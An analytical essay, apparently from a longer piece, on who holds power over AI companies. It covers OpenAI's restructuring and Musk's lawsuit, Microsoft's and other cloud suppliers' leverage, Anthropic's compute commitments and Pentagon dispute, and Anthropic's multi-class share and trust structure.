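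SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI on 26 December 2025, two months after the restructuring, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). It evidently accepted that a nonprofit would appoint every director. Perhaps it cared about returns and was happy to leave control to others, or it may have expected the Foundation never to use its control against investors. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen also doubts that the Foundation will use its control. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory" because nothing suggests that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the company. The old board arguably tried to do so in November 2023, but it was defeated, so the episode does little to refute him. A better test would be a decision by the Foundation that costs shareholders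 billions of dollars and that they try to reverse.

### A donor goes to court

Musk tried to enforce the mission as a donor. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) recounts that he had given OpenAI $38 million before he left its board in 2018. That is less than a third of the $137 million in cash that OpenAI raised as a nonprofit. Supervising charities is generally a job for attorneys general, so a donor who wants to sue has to show that he gave on particular terms. Musk claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's leaders had broken it to enrich themselves.

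Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. If he had won, one former donor would have undone an arrangement that two states had spent a year negotiating.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment. Because he filed in 2024, the trust claim failed if the harm came before August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim failed if it came before August 2022. Musk said he had understood only in 2023 how far OpenAI had moved from its nonprofit origins. OpenAI answered that he had been close enough to the company to know earlier.

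Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust if they found that the claim was filed too late. Musk is therefore right that nobody ruled on the merits, but he might still have lost on them. He also had a commercial reason to sue, since he owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

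Musk promised to appeal. On 19 May he asked the trial court to make its decision on these claims final, because he could not normally appeal while the rest of the case was open. By early autumn the court had not ruled on that request and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. His company xAI has appealed in a separate trade secrets case against OpenAI.

The rest of the lawsuit concerns competition law, and the judge has expressed doubt about those claims because AI companies compete fiercely. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the remaining claims, including OpenAI's counterclaims.

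Musk's case leaves open whether a donor who sues promptly could hold an AI company to its founding purpose. Few people would have the money or the motive to bring such a suit. The attorneys general had an advantage because they could intervene before the restructuring was complete, when OpenAI still had a reason to make concessions.

### Who will own the shares next?

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported. Altman said in September that the company would not list that year because of concerns about AI safety. It kept raising money privately, in a round that could value it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's potential mega IPO joins ranks of world's biggest listings* (2026).

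SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI after its payment in December 2025 and agreed two months later to invest more. The new money again comes in instalments, with $10 billion due in July and $10 billion in October. But if OpenAI lists its shares, SoftBank may have to pay sooner, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). A listing could therefore reduce the leverage SoftBank gains by holding money back.

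Shareholders of a listed company can still put pressure on its board by selling their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock. It also reduces directors' and executives' wealth, which may concern them more than a private investor's complaints.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders was due to hold about 3.2% of the main class of shares after the company's listing, based on figures from Financial Express. Amazon and Google were each due to own more than 5% of the company, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. Once the shares trade publicly and any restrictions on early sales expire, Anthropic's employees can sell on the exchange, so the company cannot punish a critic by excluding her from a tender offer. OpenAI's employees still have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

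## What power comes from supplying computing, cash and contracts?

Amazon and Google each own more than 5% of Anthropic, but they would have power over it even if they owned no shares, because it trains and runs its models on their chips. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if it badly wants what A provides, and less if it can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

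Emerson defined A's power over B as the resistance from B that A could overcome, so A may have a great deal of power without using it. When two firms depend heavily on each other, neither dominates, but each can seriously harm the other. If B is the weaker party, it can improve its position by learning to do without what A provides, finding another source, or joining with A's other customers so that A has nobody else to deal with.

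In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out what became known as resource dependence theory. They argued that outsiders have most power over an organisation when they supply something important, can choose who gets it and on what terms, and have few competitors. An electricity company, for example, supplies something vital but has little power over its customers if the law makes it serve everyone at a published price.

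### Who decides what the contract leaves open?

A long contract also limits a supplier's choices, but no contract covers everything. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), argued that whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. This right, which they called residual control, gives the owner an advantage whenever something unforeseen happens and the two sides have to renegotiate.

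Suppose a developer and a cloud company together earn 100 a year. If they parted, the developer would earn 20 while it looked for other chips, and the cloud company would earn 50 by renting its chips to someone else. Staying together is therefore worth an extra 30. If they split that equally, the developer gets 35 and the cloud company gets 65. More generally, if they earn V together, d is what the developer could earn alone and p is what the cloud company could earn alone, then

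Developer's share = (V + d − p)/2

If the developer finds a second supplier that would let it earn 40 without the first, its share rises from 35 to 45, even if it never buys from the second supplier.

Ownership also affects what people are willing to invest. If a training method that works only on this cloud company's chips would raise the two companies' joint earnings by 10, the developer would keep just 5 of the gain. It would therefore refuse to spend 6 on the method, even though the companies would gain 10 between them.

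### Microsoft's power over OpenAI in 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, beginning an exclusive partnership (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). In January 2023 Microsoft promised a reported $10 billion more. OpenAI ran its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and gave Microsoft a licence to use and sell them.

Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board had the right to decide when the company had achieved it. In principle, a majority of the directors could have denied Microsoft OpenAI's most valuable technology. But a financial test may have limited that power. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits for the earliest investors.

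Microsoft had no seat on the board that dismissed Altman, yet Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, called Microsoft "clearly the power player". OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without Azure, and its contract with Microsoft stopped it from using another cloud provider. Semafor reported on the weekend of the dismissal that OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, and that a large part of the investment was credit to spend on Azure. The contract isn't public, so it is unclear whether Microsoft could lawfully have cut off OpenAI's computing, and neither company has said that Microsoft threatened to.

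The licence may have mattered more than the computing, because it would have let Microsoft keep using the models if OpenAI's staff had accepted its job offer. Nadella told an interviewer that week, "We are below them, above them, around them." In the formula above, p and d are what Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively, would have had after a break. The licence raised p, and the staff's threat to resign lowered d.

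Microsoft needed OpenAI too, because it had built OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software, which helps explain why Nadella preferred returning Altman to OpenAI over hiring him. After the settlement, Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board, then gave it up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. It probably lost little, since it had managed without a seat in 2023.

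### How the contract changed

OpenAI wanted more computing than Microsoft was willing to build. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft first declined to supply it. The two companies made larger changes to their agreement that October and again in April 2026.

| | Until January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI buys computing | Azure only | Anywhere, but with $250 billion more for Azure | Anywhere, with Azure as the main cloud |
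| Who sells access to its models | OpenAI and Microsoft, on Azure | Mostly Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, though usually Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Excludes AGI | To 2032, including models built after AGI | To 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | An independent panel must confirm OpenAI's claim | Payments no longer depend on it |

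Microsoft was in a good position to bargain in October 2025 because OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure and SoftBank's deadline made waiting expensive. Microsoft gave up its right to be offered new computing orders first, but it got the $250 billion commitment and ensured that a sudden announcement of AGI would not end its licence. OpenAI's nonprofit board could no longer end Microsoft's access on its own judgement, which had been the board's strongest contractual right against OpenAI's largest supplier.

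By April 2026 OpenAI had a serious alternative to Microsoft. Amazon had agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion order with Amazon's cloud business, according to index.vn's *openai and microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. But OpenAI could not fully use Amazon's network of business customers while Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Microsoft gave up that right in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* adds that these payments now have a total cap and no longer depend on OpenAI's technical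 progress.

Both companies have found alternatives, so Emerson's rule implies that each has less power over the other than it had in 2023. Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and it has begun selling Anthropic's models. But signing new contracts does not move existing workloads. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of business its commercial customers had contracted for. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would have to find other customers for a large amount of data-centre capacity.

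### What the Federal Trade Commission found

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, using documents they had ordered the companies to hand over. Their January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, found that the cloud companies had received equity, a share of revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services.

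A requirement to spend an investment on the investor's own cloud makes the cash less useful to a developer's board than it appears. A developer that must spend $1 billion this way becomes more dependent on the investor and can't use the money to find a second supplier. A right to be consulted doesn't give a supplier a vote, but it lets the supplier object before the board has committed itself.

The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships could make it expensive for developers to change suppliers and could give cloud companies confidential information about their competitors, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to the part of the report about possible harm to competition. The documents predate the contract changes of 2025 and 2026, so the findings are a better guide to how these partnerships began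 than to their present terms.

### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

Anthropic buys computing from more suppliers than OpenAI did in 2023 and has promised them far more money. Reports of the total range from $417 billion to about $800 billion, and Anthropic's own latest figure is higher still. These figures differ mostly because they include different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
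| $54.6 billion | Computing purchases that Anthropic could not cancel at the end of 2025 |
| $417 billion | Long-term agreements due to begin in 2026 or 2027 |
| $518 billion | Deals with six suppliers in a confidential draft of the prospectus |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | The $417 billion, plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
| $782 billion to $807 billion | Every deal with a stated amount in the October prospectus |
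| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same total on 10 November |

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives both of the lowest figures and reports that commitments passed $417 billion "by early 2026". UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, relaying a *Fortune* report, dates the same sum to 31 December 2025. Anthropic's later totals combine agreements signed by the end of an accounting period with those signed soon after. If the $417 billion was calculated the same way, both dates are partly right.

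CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* breaks the total down into $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and at least $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic can largely cancel the xAI deal at 90 days' notice, and the AMD deal has no fixed price. The other four come to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

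A month later the public prospectus listed more suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* totalled the deals at $782 billion to $807 billion, and Mowshowitz also put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The increase comes from new deals with the data-centre companies Nscale and Lambda, bigger purchases from xAI, Microsoft and Google, and $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) from 2028 to 2031.

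Anthropic published its own total a week later, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That total, $895.4 billion, excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements with no fixed commitment, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Tom's Hardware's sum of the named deals falls to $637 billion without the open-ended deals for TPUs and AMD's chips. The official total must therefore include at least $258 billion that Anthropic either had not itemised in October or agreed to only later.

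Most of Anthropic's compute commitments are not due soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year. It can probably pay the first year's bill without growing, but it can't pay the later ones unless it grows a great deal.

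### Do large orders bind the buyer or the supplier?

Anthropic's contracts strongly support the view that supply contracts bind the buyer. The company must pay Google and Amazon a minimum whether or not it uses their machines, and it can leave either contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Amodei has said he plans for growth near the tenth percentile of his forecasts so that Anthropic can still pay if demand disappoints. But he can't forecast how much computing a cautious board might decide not to use.

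Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers matter for safety decisions. If directors withdrew a model from sale, the company would lose the revenue and still owe its suppliers. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A pause in training might cost much less than withdrawing a model, at least at first. At least 66% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. The company has more demand than it can serve, so it could sell the freed computing to customers until rivals' newer models attracted them away.

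Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their clouds while developing their own. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales through Amazon and Google, and Reuters calculates that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Either company could reduce Anthropic's sales without breaking a computing contract, for example by promoting a competing model more heavily.

The opposite view is that a supplier with one enormous customer can't afford to let it fail. Broadcom has taken on much of the risk that Anthropic will default. In October 2026 banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must make up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data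 center commitments*. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion. Its maximum liability could reach about $43 billion. The equipment might also be hard to lease again, because fewer companies can use TPUs than Nvidia's chips.

Broadcom has also agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's lease payments in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic pays 9% interest on the notes. If it misses revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Broadcom can therefore get a larger stake if business goes badly, which is when other investors would be least willing to provide money.

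Amazon and Google have even more to lose as shareholders. Each held a stake worth over $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Google's contract, worth about $121 billion over a little more than seven years, brings it less than $17 billion of revenue a year. Risking a stake that large to charge somewhat more for chips would be foolish. The same stakes could also give both companies a reason to resist a safety decision that lowered Anthropic's value, even though much of the stock held by its strategic partners carries no votes.

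The orders bind both sides. Once a supplier has signed, it has little choice about the capacity it has promised, and its investment gives it a reason to keep the customer in business. But it keeps its power over what the contract leaves open, such as who gets scarce new chips first and what extra capacity costs. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 at significantly higher prices than it pays under its long contracts, and this helped turn an operating profit into a loss. An AI company that wants to grow quickly will need its suppliers' goodwill to get capacity it has not yet ordered.

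Anthropic has tried to reduce its dependence in the way Emerson described, by finding other sources. It can spread its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it has started to lease equipment for data centres that other companies run for it. But it still depends on Google more than its number of suppliers suggests. Google designs TPUs, including those that other companies lease to Anthropic, and these chips account for about 40% of everything Anthropic has promised or expects to spend. That share includes Broadcom's leases, Google's cloud contract and the capacity reserved for later years.

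Investors bought $81.3 billion of stock in Anthropic's listing, and Anthropic says that raising money this way could give it more freedom to choose equipment. However, AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC separately bought another $26 billion of stock. All six supply Anthropic or make chips for companies that do.

### When the supplier is also the owner

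DeepMind's founders tried to get legal independence from Google, which supplied their money and computing. When they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they negotiated an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that the agreement gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind might develop. Google never published the names of the board's members, and nobody outside the company knows whether the board could have enforced its rights.

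Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure like those of nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. *Business Insider* reported later that year that they had considered a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that many British charities use. With such a structure, Google would have kept paying for research it no longer controlled. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021.

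DeepMind had little bargaining power with Google. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and a Google company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Its revenue came mainly from Google's other businesses. Google also owned the code, the patents and the computers, so researchers who left could not have taken them. They could have threatened to resign together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but no other company was offering to hire them all and supply the computers.

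In Grossman and Hart's terms, Google had residual control over everything DeepMind used except its people. A well-written contract might protect a subsidiary's research budget or establish an ethics board, but the owner still decides whatever the contract doesn't mention. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined laboratory. He gained authority over more people and computing, but Google can take that authority away.

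Even if Google had agreed to the new structure, DeepMind would still have depended on Google's money and chips. The founders might have won the right to refuse Google's instructions, but they would have needed another source of funding to use that right often. In 2023, OpenAI had a nonprofit board with full legal control and still could not ignore Microsoft.

### When the customer is the state

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. The department later asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not give up its exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the talks failed in February 2026.

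The two sides were bargaining over residual control, the right to decide on uses that the contract did not mention. "All lawful purposes" would give the department all of those decisions, while Anthropic's exceptions would let the company keep some of them. A missile maker has no such rights after delivery, but an AI company continues to update its product and can train a model to refuse.

The department had limited power as a customer. The whole contract was worth about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Salancik asked large US defence contractors about their hiring of women and found that those that relied more on government sales were generally more responsive. This suggests that a company with so little military revenue would resist, as Anthropic did.

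The government had powers that ordinary customers lack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. This meant defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department either. Anthropic estimates it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has assessed that figure. Anthropic's directors may accept such a loss for the sake of its mission, but they can't stop the government from increasing it.

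Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on one designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment and acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) names Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao as the majority and Karen LeCraft Henderson as the dissenter.

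The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the law in the San Francisco case requires a hostile motive. The majority in Washington held that the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not, and that it was enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during a military operation. The judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions and that Anthropic had objected to one possible operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates. Any supplier that maintains its own AI model could present the same risk.

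Seventeen former national security officials support Anthropic's request for a new hearing. They argue that Hegseth announced his conclusion first and found reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also fear that if the government can punish a supplier for safeguards it dislikes, other AI companies will avoid adding them.

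The government also depends on Anthropic to some extent. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the government used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, and that officials remain interested in Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. However, OpenAI and Google have signed their own agreements with the department, so it has alternatives for most purposes. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complained that Anthropic would not allow battlefield management or weapons development. Those refusals would go well beyond the two exceptions Anthropic has described, so the two sides disagree even about what Anthropic has refused.

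Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, or the Supreme Court intervenes, contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the department, despite Anthropic's victory in San Francisco.

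## Can employees' and founders' power be written into the charter?

Anthropic's founders, employees and suppliers could put pressure on its board long before the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. The charter it adopted for the listing turns some of that informal authority into voting rights. The seven co-founders have one class of stock and the other employees have another, while the suppliers' shares carry almost no votes. How much power employees gain depends on what they can vote on and who counts as an employee.

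### The trust's escape clause

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to elect directors comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. Longterm Wiki quotes a promise that the trust would get its board majority "within 4 years", even if the company was slow to reach its fundraising milestones. The trustees choose their own successors, so investors cannot vote a trustee out.

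However, Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained seats.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had not published the details and had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

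The larger the majority required to change the trust, the fewer votes it takes to protect it. If stockholders needed 75% of the votes, any group with just over 25% could block the change. If they needed 90%, just over 10% would be enough. Founders and employees with enough voting stock could therefore protect the trust by refusing to join the investors.

There is a good argument for some clause of this kind, because Fried's warning about guardians who can override investors applies most strongly when nobody can remove them. Stein-Perlman complained mainly that outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had made removal too easy.

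### Five classes of stock

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve collective voting control for the founders in most corporate matters. Its leaders had never had extra votes. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, and that the co-founders' stakes were small for a technology company. With one vote per share, they could easily have lost a shareholder vote.

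The prospectus describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
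| F | The founders' company, one share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. If the Class A shares have A votes between them, the number of votes on the Class F share, x, must satisfy

x/(x + A) = 0.501, so x ≈ 1.004A

If Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, the founders' votes double too, so new investors can't dilute their voting power. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns that the interests of the trust, the founders' company and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and calls the structure unprecedented among public companies.

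The founders also own Class A shares. According to figures from Financial Express, each founder's personal holdings were due to carry 1.6% of all general votes after the listing. Together with the Class F share, that gives the seven founders about 61% of those votes. They hold roughly a tenth of the equity, an estimate that derives the total number of shares from Lichtenberg's report that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company.

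Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the recipients vote independently, the founders' combined share of the vote will fall only to about 52%, because giving away equity does not affect the Class F share. Some recipients will not vote independently, since Dario Amodei already has the right to vote 4.6 million of his former shares, which donor-advised funds now hold.

Investors may have accepted this because unequal voting is common among the companies they most want to own. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders whose companies have the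 best prospects are also best able to demand control, so these figures don't show that founder control improves returns.

Class N stock lets suppliers invest without getting votes, except in the few cases where the law requires them. Chip and cloud companies bought $26 billion of stock alongside the listing, all of it Class N, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock generally becomes Class A and gains a vote. Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would harm its rights, so Amazon and Google could help block a change aimed at Class N.

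### How seven founders cast one vote

The seven founders usually decide by majority how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann cannot take part, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and, according to the prospectus, people often call him a co-founder. He may be eligible for Class E instead.

The public decides the outcome only if the founders can't reach a majority. The Class F votes then divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal, it passes with 70% of the total.

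The fallback should rarely apply while all seven founders remain. Seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so it applies only if somebody abstains or there are more than two options. It becomes more likely after one founder leaves, because the other six can split three to three. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a machine-translated account of the final prospectus, adds that the fallback requires a quorum and that some decisions, which it doesn't list, need more than a simple majority of the founders.

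As founders leave, those who remain gain power. It takes three of five founders to direct the founders' share of the vote, but only two if three remain. Those two could then outvote all public shareholders, which may be why the charter sets a minimum number of founders.

According to Libnanews, if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins. When it ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Lichtenberg, writing about the October version of the prospectus, mentions only the 90 days. If Libnanews is right, and the number fell below three on 1 January 2030 and stayed there, the founders would not lose the share until late June 2031. Dissolving the founders' company could also end the arrangement.

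The trust would keep its own seats, and Class A holders would then elect the other directors. The board would also divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, as described in the Reuters report on KSL. Shareholders could replace only about a third of the board at each annual meeting, which would slow down both a hostile buyer and ordinary investors who had lost confidence in the directors.

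Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports this view. In October 2026, four of the five seats had trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, unlike Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees.

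### Replacing the chief executive

If the trustees want Dario Amodei dismissed and the directors they elected refuse, the trustees can remove those directors and elect others. The founders have no vote on these seats, so the Class F share cannot stop the replacements.

To dismiss the chief executive, the new directors would need a majority of the board. Anthropic says the Class T directors will make up a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats. But if HeadTopics is right that the founders could block the trust's candidate for the seventh seat, the trust's three directors could face three opponents, among them Dario and Daniela Amodei. A motion to dismiss the chief executive would then fail on a tied vote. The trust may be able to replace him only if it filled the seventh seat with a suitable person before the dispute began.

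Even if Anthropic's trust got its four votes, it would still have to find a successor whom the staff would accept, because the company's share classes don't stop employees from resigning. OpenAI's directors had a clear majority for removing Sam Altman in 2023, but their first choice of interim chief executive turned against the decision within two days.

### Electing a director outside the trust's control

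Four of the seven founders can win this vote for their candidate even if the other three and all outside shareholders vote against her. The Class F share gives her 50.1% of the votes, and her four supporters' own shares add 6.4%, so she wins by 56.5% to 43.5%.

The three dissenting founders may vote their personal shares as they like, since the decision about the Class F share does not bind them. A founder can leave that decision to the public Class A holders by abstaining, but only when the other founders are evenly divided. If one of the four supporters abstained, the founders would be split three to three, the Class F share would follow the Class A vote, and the candidate would lose because most Class A holders opposed her.

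Class E gives employees no say in this election if its "limited matters" exclude ordinary board seats, as the description of Class F implies. Employees can vote any Class A shares they own, but they will not outvote a majority of the founders.

### Ending the trust's rights

The most serious threat to the trust is an amendment that abolishes its right to elect directors. If shareholders as a whole filled those seats instead, the founders would elect the entire board. The founders would have a strong motive to seek the amendment if the trust had just dismissed one of them.

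Delaware's ordinary rules give the trust two defences. The board would normally have to propose the amendment, and the trust elects most of the directors. Class T would also vote separately on any change that harmed its rights, so the trustees could block it. The 2023 failsafe could work without the trustees' consent only if the certificate of incorporation made their rights conditional from the start, allowing a large enough vote by other stockholders to change or end them.

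A merger can sometimes avoid a class vote, because Delaware courts have held that a class's right to vote on amendments does not automatically extend to a merger with the same effect. A certificate can extend the right to such mergers. The board would still have to approve the merger, and the trustees could replace their directors if they learned of the plan in time.

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Several facts fit this reading. Anthropic already had a clause for changing the trust without the trust's consent. The company told investors it had planned for the possible end of Class T to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and Libnanews says Class T has its own amendment conditions. Giving employees a separate class would also make sense if Anthropic wanted their consent to such an important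 decision.

The prospectus's cover says only that Class E votes on "certain limited matters". Neither the cover nor Mowshowitz's summary says whether the trust is one of those matters or how large a majority of employees would have to agree. Libnanews does not give the conditions for amending Class T either. The certificate of incorporation should contain these terms, and any assessment of the trust's independence is provisional without them.

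"Overrule" could also mean different things. A right to reverse a particular decision would let the founders and employees reinstate a dismissed chief executive at once. With only a right to end the trust's powers, they would have to end those powers and then elect new directors, who could rehire him. If this took months, he might have joined another company by then, and the staff might have grown used to his successor.

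The majority required of employees could decide the matter. Suppose Anthropic has 5,000 eligible employees with one vote each.

| Share of all employees who must agree | Votes needed to overrule the trust | Employees who can save it by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 2,501 | 2,500 |
| Two-thirds | 3,334 | 1,667 |
| Four-fifths | 4,000 | 1,001 |

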